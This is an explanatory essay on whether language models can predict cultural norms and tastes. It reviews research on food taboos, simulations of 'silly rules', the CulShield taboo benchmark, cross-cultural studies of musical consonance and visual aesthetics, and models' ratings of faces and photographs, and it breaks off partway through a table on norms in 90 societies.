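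A taboo is a norm, but it often affects preferences, because few people want to eat what disgusts them. But in some Fijian villages, moray eel and sea turtle are prized foods that nearly all women say they must avoid while pregnant. A model could therefore predict a pregnant woman's tastes correctly and still be wrong about what she will eat. The studies below measure norms, and in some cases behaviour, but not tastes.

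### Two explanations of the pig taboo

In 1966 the anthropologist Mary Douglas explained the ban on pork in Leviticus, a book of the Hebrew Bible, as a matter of classification. In her view, people treat things that don't fit their categories as dangerous. Proper livestock in Leviticus have cloven hooves and chew the cud, and pigs have only the hooves. Marvin Harris, another anthropologist, gave an environmental explanation in 1974, arguing that pigs needed too much water.

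If Douglas was right, a predictor needs to know how a people sorts animals, and should expect taboos on any that fall between groups. If Harris was right, it needs to know about rainfall and farming, and should expect people to forbid pork in dry places but not in wet ones.

Both explanations have problems. Leviticus also forbids camel, which fits Douglas's account but is hard to explain by a shortage of water. But Leviticus states its categories in the same passage as its bans, so a predictor that had learned the categories there would have read the bans too. Douglas later withdrew the theory. Price thinks most environmental explanations of taboos don't fit the facts, and adds that one can always think of some practical benefit of avoiding something.

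According to Price, taboos protect the activities through which a society reproduces itself, so they cluster around eating, sex, speech and changes such as birth and death. This account would help a predictor guess which parts of life have taboos, but not which foods or words a society forbids.

### Why meat attracts so many taboos

Most food taboos concern animals. Price summarises an explanation that Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete proposed in 2003. Spoiled meat can make people very ill and does not always look or smell bad, so evolution may have left people wary of meat even though they crave it. When many people in a group avoid a food, avoiding it comes to seem right. People also feel disgust when they imagine themselves in the place of someone eating it, which gives them a reason to object.

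Price accepts this as part of the explanation but thinks guilt about killing creatures like ourselves matters more. The Nukak of the Amazon see tapirs as like people, and many Westerners treat dogs as members of the family.

A predictor that had to guess a people's food taboos should therefore guess animals, which improves its chances but doesn't tell it whether the animal is a pig, a dog or a tapir. A question such as "Is tapir taboo?" may also have no single answer, because a taboo can cover only some people or some uses of the animal. Nukak women and children must not eat white-lipped peccary, but the men hunt it and usually cook it away from the camp. The Desana of Brazil did not eat tapir, but they killed and smoked tapirs to trade with other groups.

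### Fijian taboos and fish poisoning

Some of the best evidence that taboos can have practical benefits comes from three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people get most of their protein from reef fish. Some of these fish contain ciguatera toxins, which come from a microscopic organism. The toxins build up along the food chain, so large predators are often the most dangerous to eat. They can also harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, interviewed 60 randomly chosen adults, of whom 58 per cent remembered at least one poisoning.

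They then went through a list of 17 foods with mothers and asked which ones were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Seventy women answered about pregnancy:

| Foods | Share of women reporting a taboo in pregnancy |
|---|---|
| Rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark, sea turtle | Over 87 per cent |
| Octopus, porcupine fish, freshwater eel, meat from land animals, spices | About 13 to 37 per cent |
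| Shellfish, sweets, yams, fruit, dairy, cassava, vegetables | Under 5 per cent |

The top row shows the five foods that Henrich and Henrich put on the list as examples of toxic species. During breastfeeding, only a slim majority of women still reported a taboo on shark, and most no longer reported one on turtle.

The researchers also collected the histories of 75 women and 269 pregnancies. The chance of fish poisoning was 7 per cent a year when the women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.3 per cent during pregnancy and 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding.

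Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that this does not prove the taboos prevented poisoning, because women may change their habits in other ways at these times. Nearly all the women reported the main taboos, so there was no comparison group without them. The rate for pregnancy also represents only about nine poisonings, all reported from memory, since the women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant. Poisoning was rarest during breastfeeding, when fewer of the taboos applied, so something else probably helped.

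Price objects that a benefit is not a cause. Someone who washes their hands compulsively catches fewer colds, but that does not explain the compulsion. Henrich and Henrich don't claim that Fijian women worked out the danger and made rules to avoid it, though this would be a good objection if they did. Fewer than 5 per cent of the women said they had learned any of the taboos from experience. Most had learned from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and many also from elders or respected "wise women". If people tend to copy women who are healthy and successful, useful taboos can spread without anyone knowing why they are useful. The benefit would then help explain why the taboo exists, even though nobody follows it for that reason.

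### The harmless foods on the Fijian list

Some women also reported taboos on foods that posed no such danger. Freshwater eels are not toxic, but villagers consider them very similar to moray eels. Henrich and Henrich suspected that women who had received unclear advice extended the taboo on moray eels to freshwater eels. Consistent with this, women who reported a taboo on freshwater eel agreed less with the usual answers about other foods (87 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the rest). A language model that predicted a taboo on catfish from one on eel would be making the same kind of inference.

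Octopus fits Douglas's idea better. When the researchers asked 140 adults what kind of creature squid and octopus are, 44 per cent called them fish, 39 per cent put them with other animals, and 15 per cent did not know. All the women who reported a taboo on meat from land animals included pork, and only one mentioned beef.

An outsider who guessed that no food was taboo in pregnancy would match what most women said about 12 of the 17 foods, and one who guessed that only the five toxic species were taboo would match it for all 17. However, the researchers had chosen the list with toxic species in mind, and the same rule would do worse elsewhere.

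In Komodo, Indonesia, breastfeeding women must not eat parrotfish or rabbitfish, and they also avoid sea urchins and shellfish, according to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*. Parrotfish and rabbitfish feed mostly on algae, so they are not the large predators that the rule covers. In Kiribati, a health official quoted in *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati* said that pregnant women don't eat octopus because the baby would be bald.

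Sikuani women in Colombia come closer to the Fijian pattern. During pregnancy they mainly avoid large, carnivorous or sharp-toothed fish, which they associate with illness caused by spirits. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* reports that carnivorous fish accumulate more pesticides and heavy metals. But pesticides are too recent to explain how an old taboo began, so treating them as its origin would mistake a benefit for a cause, as Price warns.

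### How a rule with no direct benefit can help a group

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with speed limits. They call a rule silly if nobody else gains or loses anything material, as with many dress codes, though such a rule may still mean a great deal to those who follow it.

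One example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes overlong arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An AI system that learned to make arrows by keeping only the useful steps would break the same rules as this man.

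Punishment can keep such a rule going, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether silly rules could benefit the group. They simulated groups of 100 members, some of whom always punish rule-breaking while the others never do. In each interaction, an outsider can break a rule at one member's expense while another member looks on. The outsider complies only if the onlooker is a punisher. With an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. With a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. Punishers also give up a small amount each time to show that they are punishers.

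Ignoring this small loss, belonging to the group is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share of punishers, so members estimate it from what they have seen and leave if staying no longer seems worthwhile. If a member has counted *a* punishers and *b* non-punishers, the estimate is *a* / (*a* + *b*). In a settled group, members start with counts of 30 and 20, which gives 0.6. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers the estimate only slightly, to 30/51, or about 0.59.

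The researchers then simulated a loss of confidence by reducing the starting counts to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.6, but one non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4. Membership then starts to seem unwise, so members may leave a good group after a little bad luck.

Silly rules give members more evidence. If nine rules in ten are silly, members see ten interactions in the time it takes a group without silly rules to see one, and the extra nine put no victim's payoff at risk. The simulations had three main results:

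- In settled groups, silly rules were a burden. Groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often as the cost of showing that one would punish went up.
- After a loss of confidence, silly rules helped if they were cheap enough. When nine rules in ten were silly, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised, if they survived at all.
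- When the share of punishers really had fallen to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster. This was better for the members, because staying had become a losing bet.

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied a different benefit of taboos, using simulated agents that started with no rules and learned by trial and error while foraging for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so agents had trouble connecting the illness with the berry. They were better at learning to avoid it when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished whoever ate it.

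The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry, and the agents did even better. The published version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, argues that they improved because the extra taboo helped them learn to enforce and follow rules in general, including the rule that protects them from poison.

Neither simulation shows that real taboos arose in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones, which may not be true of people with limited time. But both simulations give a reason to expect that groups that rely on members to punish one another will have some rules with no direct benefit.

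### Predicting that a taboo exists, and predicting what it is

These explanations don't depend on what the silly rule forbids. The extra taboo should have helped Köster's agents just as much if it had applied to a different harmless berry. So a predictor could be nearly certain that a society has taboos on some harmless foods and still have little idea which ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a similar lesson for AI systems. Important rules should differ between places only when something causes the difference, whereas silly rules "can vary for any reason, or none". A system that ignored this distinction would overestimate how often other societies share familiar dress codes and underestimate how often they share familiar rules against dangerous driving.

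The distinction is hard to apply because a rule's purpose may not be obvious. A visitor who didn't know about ciguatera might think the Fijian taboo on moray eel was as silly as the one on octopus. Still, some foods are more likely to be taboo than others. Of the five foods that a minority of Fijian women reported as taboo, four were animals, one resembled a dangerous species and one was hard to classify. For some foods, such clues can raise the odds of a taboo well above chance, though they are rarely conclusive.

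### CulShield and the gap between knowing and acting

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) introduces CulShield, the largest recent test of taboos in language models. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract possible taboos from travel and culture websites. They kept a taboo if at least two statements supported it or if it came from an authoritative source, such as a government publication, and three experts checked the results. CulShield contains 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories.

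There are three kinds of questions, each in English, Chinese and Spanish. Some ask about a taboo directly, such as whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man. (In China, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful.) Others move the situation to a country without the taboo, to test whether a model wrongly applies the taboo there. The third kind hides the taboo in an ordinary request, such as one for help choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend. A good answer would point out the problem.

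He and colleagues tested ten models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Right about taboos when asked | Wrongly forbids harmless acts | Violates the taboo in a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 77 per cent | 21 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 76 per cent | 13 per cent | 67 per cent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 per cent | 20 per cent | 71 per cent |
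| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 per cent | 11 per cent | 87 per cent |
| PolyLM-13B | 45 per cent | 42 per cent | 92 per cent |

The first two columns need to be read together, because a model that answered "no" to everything would appear to recognise most taboos but would also forbid many harmless acts. PolyLM did little better than guessing. The other models clearly recognised some taboos, yet they usually went along with requests that broke them. The researchers also checked whether models avoided breaking the specific taboos they recognised. GPT-4o-mini recognised 95 per cent of the taboos in English but violated roughly seven in ten of those.

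Because of this gap, judging a model's knowledge from its behaviour, or the reverse, can be misleading. But the violation rates are weak evidence of how often models offend people in everyday use. Annotators were instructed to delete any request that failed to make a model violate the taboo, so the remaining requests tend to cause violations. The scoring was also strict, because an answer that avoided the offensive act still counted as a violation if it didn't identify the problem.

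Some of the items are not really taboos either. To guide GPT-4o in writing the requests, the researchers gave it one example that treats Spain's ban on smoking in public places as a taboo and suggests asking for a story in which two characters smoke in a busy café. The ban is a law, and the story would shock few Spaniards. Another item, that a man should wait for a woman to offer a handshake, is etiquette.

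The models are now old, and most were small even when new. Training can also narrow the gap. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sample answers that declined such requests and explained why, and on answers from the World Values Survey. Violations in English fell from 67.5 to 23.3 per cent, while accuracy on direct questions rose only from 75.6 to 78.1 per cent. So the model seems mostly to have learned to apply information it already had. When the researchers left out the survey answers, violations fell about as far, but accuracy dropped to 69 per cent because the model identified taboos too readily.

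### What a test of inference would need

CulShield takes all its taboos from websites that the models may have read in training, so it measures whether models can recall and use what people have written, not whether they can infer unrecorded taboos. The models were more accurate about English-speaking countries, Western Europe and Confucian cultures than about Orthodox Europe and West and South Asia, which He and colleagues attribute to gaps in the training data. That is a natural explanation if the models are mostly recalling what they read.

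Testing whether models can infer taboos would require taboos that are absent from their training data, probably from unpublished fieldwork, and things that people do not forbid. For CulShield's harmless cases, the researchers usually picked another country at random and had other models check that the act was acceptable there. This is a weak check for cultures that models know little about. A checklist like the Fijian one works better, because the same people answer about every food.

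The checklist would have to specify who must avoid the food and when. It would also need a date, since taboos lapse. In *Unravelling taboos and cultural beliefs associated with hidden hunger*, elderly women in Uganda recalled that women once could not eat mudfish or chicken but now do. A model trained only on old accounts would wrongly predict that women there still avoid both foods.

Researchers could give the model information in stages and ask it at each stage to predict what share of people would say each food is taboo. They might begin with the local foods and their dangers, then add how people classify animals, and finally add the taboos of neighbouring peoples. If the predictions improved mainly at the first stage, the model would be relying on the kind of benefit Henrich and Henrich describe. Improvement at the second stage would suggest that it was using something like Douglas's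 theory. At the last stage, the model would have to beat a baseline that copies the neighbours' taboos. Eriksson and colleagues found that models are more accurate about behaviour that people consider vulgar, so results for food might not carry over to other taboos.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind based on an ethnographic database, though such databases look like an obvious source of cases. The nearest study is *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), which compared models' labels with human ones for passages from eHRAF World Cultures, a licensed collection of writing about the world's peoples. The models were given the relevant description and only had to classify it, whereas a test of inference would have to hide it. Even then, the training text might include many of the original books and articles, and an ethnographer's failure to mention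 a taboo would not prove that it didn't exist.

Researchers can avoid contamination by inventing the norms. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 silly norms that are unlikely to appear in training text, such as a requirement to write more than 400 words, and tests whether models can learn them by watching a simulated community follow and enforce them. It cannot test whether a model could have predicted the norms beforehand, because they have no connection to a people's history, surroundings or other customs.

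## Conventions of beauty in sound, colour and form

If any preferences are missing from the text that language models learn from, tastes in sounds, colours and shapes are good candidates. People have to put taboos into words, but few ever write down, for example, which rectangles they find pleasing.

Conventions of beauty are hard to predict only if they differ between peoples. If everyone liked the same chords, a model could predict which chords people in a remote village like from what Americans write about music.

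### Chords in the Bolivian rainforest

Most Western listeners enjoy hearing C and G played together and find C with F sharp grating. Musicians call pleasant combinations consonant and grating ones dissonant. The frequencies of the notes in a consonant chord form a simple ratio, which is 3:2 for C and G. Some scientists have long suspected that people innately prefer such ratios. Others think people like consonant chords because the music they grow up with is full of them. The dispute is hard to settle because Western pop music has reached nearly everyone.

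The Tsimane', a society of about 12,000 farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon, seldom hear harmony because they usually sing and play instruments one person at a time. MIT News' *Why we like the music we do* describes a 2016 study in which Josh McDermott, Ricardo Godoy and colleagues asked Tsimane' people to rate how pleasant they found various chords. In 2011 the researchers tested 64 Tsimane', 26 people from a nearby town, 24 from the Bolivian capital and 48 Americans, about half of whom were musicians. In 2015 they tested 50 Tsimane' and 47 Americans.

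The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. Bolivian townspeople and city-dwellers slightly preferred consonant chords. Americans, especially musicians, preferred them more strongly.

The Tsimane' understood the task. They reacted to laughter and gasps much as the other groups did, and they disliked roughness, the harsh sound of two frequencies too close together for the ear to separate fully. They could also hear the difference between consonant and dissonant chords. Even when McDermott and colleagues compared the 16 Tsimane' who did best on a listening test with the 16 Americans who did worst, only the Americans preferred consonant chords.

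*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (McPherson, Dolan and colleagues, 2020) further examined how the Tsimane' hear consonant chords. Two notes that form a consonant chord tend to merge, so a listener may hear them as one sound. The researchers played pairs of notes to 28 people in Boston and 31 Tsimane' from villages without electricity or phone reception, and asked whether they heard one sound or two. Both groups mistook consonant pairs for a single sound more often than dissonant pairs. When they rated the same computer-generated notes for pleasantness, the Bostonians preferred the consonant pairs by 1.21 standard deviations and the Tsimane' by 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from no preference.

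As with chili, knowing how the senses work is not enough to predict what people like. A predictor with complete information about the human ear but none about music in Boston or the Amazon would have to predict the same taste for both places.

Critics accepted that the Tsimane' are indifferent to dissonance but disputed the conclusion McDermott drew from this. A reply titled *Music perception* argues that five populations are too few to show what causes the preference, and that a bias can be innate without being universal. People have an innate aversion to bitter food, for example, but many learn to enjoy it. A weak innate bias towards consonance might likewise disappear in a society that does not perform in groups. The reply also cites a worldwide analysis of traditional music, which found that people tend to avoid dissonance, with exceptions such as Eastern European harvest songs and lullabies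 from Papua New Guinea. *The Nature and Nurture of Musical Consonance* (Bowling, Hoeschele and colleagues, 2017) also rejects McDermott's conclusion, citing evidence from other cultures, child development and comparisons between species.

These are good reasons to doubt that consonance is purely a Western invention. The five groups also differ in much besides their exposure to Western music. But even if the critics are right, an innate bias can disappear, and a predictor can't infer from the bias alone where it has. The Tsimane' may not be the only exception. A review, *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, reports that Indian listeners judge consonance quite differently from Western listeners, while Japanese listeners judge it much as Western listeners do.

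The Tsimane' custom of performing alone would probably have been an outsider's best clue. Someone who knew about it might have wondered whether people who rarely hear two notes at once would care how notes sound together, though that inference is easier to make after reading the results.

### Which tastes agree across ten countries

The largest comparison of this kind is *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (Lee, Van Geert and colleagues, 2025). It reports 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries, all living in the country where they were born. Each person rated the pleasantness of 80 items of one kind on a scale from 1 to 7. The items were rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours, or pairs of notes played together (harmony) or one after the other (melody). A computer generated each item at random from a continuous range, so the researchers did not have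 to start from the shapes and chords that Western studies usually use.

The researchers measured agreement between countries in two ways. They compared ratings across the whole range of items, which shows, for example, whether two countries like the same pairs of colours. They also compared ratings based only on the relation between an item's two parts, such as the ratio of a rectangle's width to its height, the distance between two colours on the colour wheel, or the interval between two notes. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of countries.

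| Kind of item | Agreement across the whole range | Agreement about the relation between the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Curved lines | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Pairs of colours | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Harmony | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Melody | 0.25 | 0.38 |

People everywhere liked squares best, and preferred wide rectangles to tall ones of the same proportions. The golden ratio of about 1.618 to 1, which writers on art have praised for centuries, was not especially popular in any country. South Koreans particularly liked rectangles with ratios of about 4:3 and 3:2, which are common in frames and visual media. This preference would be contingent if it came from seeing so many pictures in those shapes.

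People in different countries agreed about which colours they liked, but much less about how to combine them. In most countries, people liked pairs that included a bluish colour and disliked dark, sandy ones. Textbook complementary colours, which lie opposite each other on the colour wheel, were popular only in the United States and France. In harmony, by contrast, people in different countries disagreed about whether they liked high or low notes but mostly agreed about intervals. Mexicans did not particularly dislike the interval between C and F sharp, though, and Indians and Nigerians had only mild preferences between intervals.

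Some differences would be very hard to guess. Japanese participants liked straight lines, but French participants liked them least of all the lines they saw. A neighbouring country's tastes were sometimes a good guide, since Japan and South Korea had similar tastes throughout, but the European countries did not group together by taste.

The low figures for melody partly reflect individual taste and careless answers rather than culture, since people within a country also agreed less about melodies than about rectangles. All the participants were online, and Lee and colleagues point out that global media influence such people. Agreement about harmony might therefore come from a shared biology or from hearing the same pop songs. The Tsimane' results lend some support to the second explanation.

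The table also shows that a predictor that copied American ratings of rectangles would typically have a correlation of more than 0.8 with another country's ratings, without using any information about that country. To show that it captures cultural differences, a model would therefore have to predict where a country's ratings depart from those of other countries, as Japan's do for straight lines.

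### Liking a colour because of the things that have it

Stephen Palmer and Karen Schloss proposed a theory in 2010 that could help a language model predict colour preferences it was never told about. According to their ecological valence theory, people like a colour to the extent that they like the things they associate with it. On this account, blue is popular because people enjoy clear skies and clean water, and dark yellowish brown is unpopular because it reminds them of rotten food and excrement.

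To test the theory, Palmer and Schloss had one group of Americans name things of each colour. A second group rated how much they liked those things, and a third rated how well each thing matched the colour. Palmer and Schloss scored each colour by multiplying the two ratings for each thing named for it, then averaging the results.

In an invented example, people name two things for a shade of blue. Clear sky has a match of 0.9 and a liking of 80, and ballpoint ink has a match of 0.8 and a liking of 10. The score is the average of match times liking, which is (72 + 8) / 2, or 40. A shade of brown that reminds people of rotting fruit (0.8 and −90) and chocolate (0.5 and 80) scores (−72 + 40) / 2, or −16. The theory predicts that people will prefer the blue. In the real study, such scores accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the average ratings that 48 other Americans gave 32 colours.

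The theory had less success elsewhere. If it is right, scores based on Japanese people's associations should predict Japanese tastes better than scores based on American associations. When Kazuhiko Yokosawa, Schloss and colleagues tested this in 2016, the results supported several of the theory's predictions but not all. In 2013, Chloe Taylor and colleagues compared British adults with the Himba, a people in rural Namibia. The two groups' colour preferences had little in common, and the relationship between liking a colour and liking the things associated with it was also very different. None of the theories they tested, including Palmer and Schloss's, could explain both groups' preferences.

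Still, the theory shows how text could help a model predict a taste that nobody has stated. People seldom write that they like turquoise, but they often write about turquoise things, such as lagoons. A model could list the things a people associates with each colour, estimate how much they like those things, and calculate a score for the colour. The Himba results suggest that this would work best for societies similar to those where researchers developed the theory, which are also the ones that models have the most information about.

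### How models rate the world's music

In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (Kruspe, 2025), Kruspe asked GPT-4 and Mixtral, a French model, to rate every country's music on six qualities, including agreeableness, creativity, complexity and tradition. Each prompt contained only the country's name, the quality and an instruction to rate the music relative to all other inhabited places. Kruspe ran each prompt three times per language, using English, Spanish and Chinese for GPT-4 and English and French for Mixtral.

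Both models rated Western countries, especially the United States, highest for almost every quality. African and Asian countries got much lower ratings, with South America in between. The main exception was tradition, where India, for example, tended to do better. The language of the question made little difference. Kruspe also asked for lists of the top 100 singers, bands, composers and other musicians, and the models rarely named anyone from Africa or Asia.

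These results show a bias but not how accurately the models predict preferences, because Kruspe did not compare their ratings with any from people. For some of the qualities, a high rating for the United States may be correct. American music does have great global influence, although Music Lab showed that songs can become more popular because they are already popular. But how agreeable music is depends on who is listening, and the prompt did not mention a listener. So a low rating for Nigerian music does not show that a model would fail to predict Nigerians' own taste.

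Both models are now old, and newer ones may give more balanced ratings.

### Ratings of faces

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) compares models' ratings of faces with people's. The researchers used 102 photographs of faces that 2,513 people had already rated from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). They showed the photographs one at a time to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and told them to rate each face on the same scale and reply with only a number. The models had no information about who had rated the faces or how. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers averaged between 6 and 41 of its ratings for each face, depending on how consistent the model was.

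The models rated the faces much higher than people did, with averages from 4.41 for GPT to 5.21 for Grok, compared with 3.02 for people. But they ranked the faces in much the same order. For three of the models, ratings correlated with people's average ratings at about 0.75, and for Grok at 0.58. A typical person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.59.

Grandas and colleagues cite estimates that about 60 per cent of the variation in such ratings comes from shared taste and 40 per cent from individual taste. Individual taste lowers the correlation between one person's ratings and the average. A model that has learned from millions of people's descriptions is less affected by any one person's taste, so its higher correlation does not show that it is a better judge of human taste than humans are. The photographs and ratings have been publicly available since 2017, so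 the models may have been trained on them, though a model that had memorised the ratings would be unlikely to overrate the faces by so much.

The prompt asked the models how attractive they found each face, and their training may discourage them from calling anyone unattractive, so their generous scores may not be a failure of prediction either. The models might have done better if the researchers had asked what average score 2,513 people gave.

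The study also doesn't test cultural differences. About two-thirds of the faces were white, and the researchers did not compare raters from different societies. They do mention one difference that their photographs could not have shown. Among the Aka of Central Africa, many people file their teeth to points, and one woman compared people with unfiled teeth to chimpanzees. A model that had learned standards of beauty from dental advertisements would predict the opposite preference.

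### What an interview adds

Predicting an individual's taste requires information about that person. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) gave their system a lot of information about each participant. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs of people, animals, scenery, buildings and plants on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed them in Japanese, asking 35 questions, including what stories they liked in pictures and whether an image had ever given them goosebumps.

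The system used the interview and 255 of the person's ratings to predict the other 45. An image-recognition network, trained first on average ratings and then on the person's own, made the initial predictions. Claude looked at the photographs whose ratings a simple model had predicted poorly, consulted the interview, and proposed features that might explain the errors. Another language model scored every photograph for these features, and a final program used the scores to adjust the network's predictions.

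Other participants tried the same task for five strangers each. They saw each stranger's 255 ratings and a summary of the interview, then predicted the remaining ratings. For 22 of 30 people, the system did better than the best of their five human predictors. The human predictors tended to err towards their own ratings.

But the interview had little to do with this success. The system's average error was 0.549 points with the interview and 0.552 without it. The image-recognition network alone had an error of 0.561, and it also beat the best human predictor in 22 cases out of 30. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because the system was significantly better than the network only when it used the interview, but the interview reduced the error by only 0.003 points. The language-based features were more useful for the photographs people loved. For photographs rated 5, the full system's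 error was on average 21 per cent lower than the network's.

Language models without this machinery, which were given 12 of the person's ratings and no interview, had mixed results. GPT-5 beat the best human predictor in 16 cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 5.

The participants also rated the 45 photographs again at least two weeks later, and their new ratings were further from the old ones than the system's predictions were. The system could do this without any deep insight into the participants, because a steady guess near the middle can be closer to a person's rating than that person's own second rating. Suppose a person is equally likely to give a photograph a 2, a 3 or a 4 on any day. Two of that person's ratings will differ by 0.89 points on average, while a predictor that always says 3 will be off by only 0.67.

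The study is good evidence that a system can learn an individual's taste from hundreds of examples, but not that it can infer a taste without examples. All 30 participants did their interviews in Japanese, so the study also doesn't show whether the system could predict differences between cultures.

### Tastes that people seldom put into words

The small effect of the interview might mean that people cannot say much about what they find beautiful, which would be a problem for models that learn mainly from text. A second study by the same researchers, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi's *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), looked at how beauty feels in the body, which is even harder to describe.

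The human data came from 511 people, who each saw 18 photographs from a set of 347. They rated the beauty of each photograph from 1 to 9, chose the emotions they felt most strongly, and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash the photographs and similar questions, but no examples of human answers.

The more beautiful people found a photograph, the more they felt in the upper abdomen. Beauty had no significant relation to feelings elsewhere in the body. Most of the models' answers did not show the relation with the upper abdomen. The models reported less feeling in the hands and feet for photographs they rated as more beautiful.

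Abe and colleagues suggest that text conveys inner bodily sensations poorly. People differ in how well they notice such sensations and in the words they use for them, and nobody else can check what a person feels. A sunset is easier to write about because writer and reader can both look at it.

The researchers also discuss other possible explanations. Anthropic has trained Claude with principles that include not implying it has a body. A model with that training might give odd answers about its stomach even if it knew exactly what people feel. The method also differed, since people clicked on a picture while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. A fairer test of the models' knowledge would ask them where people report feeling something when they see a beautiful photograph.

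The models did much better on beauty itself. Their average ratings were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than people's, but rose by 0.97 points for every extra point in people's average rating. They also linked beauty to joy and satisfaction, and ugliness to disgust, as people did. But unlike people, they also tended to associate beauty with awe and surprise.

So a model can predict which photographs people find beautiful while wrongly describing how beauty feels. This makes sense if people reveal their tastes without describing them. For example, they post more photographs of sunsets than of car parks, and write warmer captions for the sunsets. Grandas and colleagues explain that models that handle images learn from at least hundreds of millions of such pairs of pictures and text, mostly from a Westernised, English-speaking web. This data can contain plenty of evidence of a taste that nobody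 has stated.

This kind of evidence is scarcest for the people whose tastes are hardest to guess. The Tsimane' villagers who were indifferent to dissonance did not post captioned recordings online, and people write little about things they are indifferent to. The training data of a model trained on the web before 2016 would have included many descriptions of dissonant chords as harsh and almost nothing to suggest that some listeners don't mind them.

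None of these studies asked a model to predict how taste differs from one country to another. Researchers could test this with the ten-country ratings by giving a model the ratings from nine countries and asking it to predict those from the tenth, with the average of the nine as the baseline. For rectangles, the baseline would be so accurate that the model could hardly improve on it. Melodies would leave more room for improvement, but the ratings are so noisy that even a perfect predictor would not score very highly. Curved lines may be the best choice, because people within each country agree about them fairly well and Japan's liking for straight lines gives the model room to improve on the baseline.

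## Predicting how societies differ

Researchers have tested whether language models can predict how norms, economic choices and opinions differ between societies. They ask a model about many societies and compare its answers with survey results from each. To do well, the model has to predict which societies score higher than others and by how much. Nobody has run a similar test of whether a model can predict in which countries people like straight lines.

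### The right order and the right distances

Suppose a survey asks people in five societies to rate how appropriate it is to sing on a bus, from −2.5 to 2.5, and two models predict each society's average rating. The numbers are invented.

| | Measured | Model A | Model B | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Society 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | 0 |
| Society 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
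| Society 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Society 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation (pattern accuracy) | | 1 | −0.1 | undefined |
| Spread ratio | | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Model A puts the societies in the right order but halves the differences between them, so doubling its predictions would make them exactly right for every society. Model B has the right amount of variation but assigns the high and low values to the wrong societies, which no rescaling can fix. Its error is larger than if it had predicted the average, 0, for all five societies.

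If a predictor with correlation r and spread ratio k gets the average across societies right, its mean squared error is 1 + k² − 2kr times that of guessing the average for every society. This relative error is 0.25 for Model A and 2.2 for Model B. For a given positive correlation, it is lowest when k equals r and exceeds 1 when k is more than twice r. For example, a model with a correlation of 0.3 does best with a spread ratio of 0.3, and does worse than guessing the average if its spread ratio is above 0.6.

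A low spread ratio can therefore be a sensible response to ignorance. A forecaster who knows little about next month's weather does best to stay close to the seasonal average.

### 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues applied both measures to everyday norms. In their survey data, 25,422 people rated how appropriate 15 behaviours (such as singing, arguing or using a mobile phone) would be in 10 situations (such as a restaurant or a public park). The researchers had four models estimate the average rating for each of the 150 combinations in each of 90 societies.

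The researchers analysed GPT-5's answers first, then filed two predictions before collecting answers from the other three models. They predicted that the models would understate the differences between societies and would be more accurate about behaviour people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

| Model | Spread ratio | Correlation across societies | Mean absolute error | Ratings too low by |
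|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
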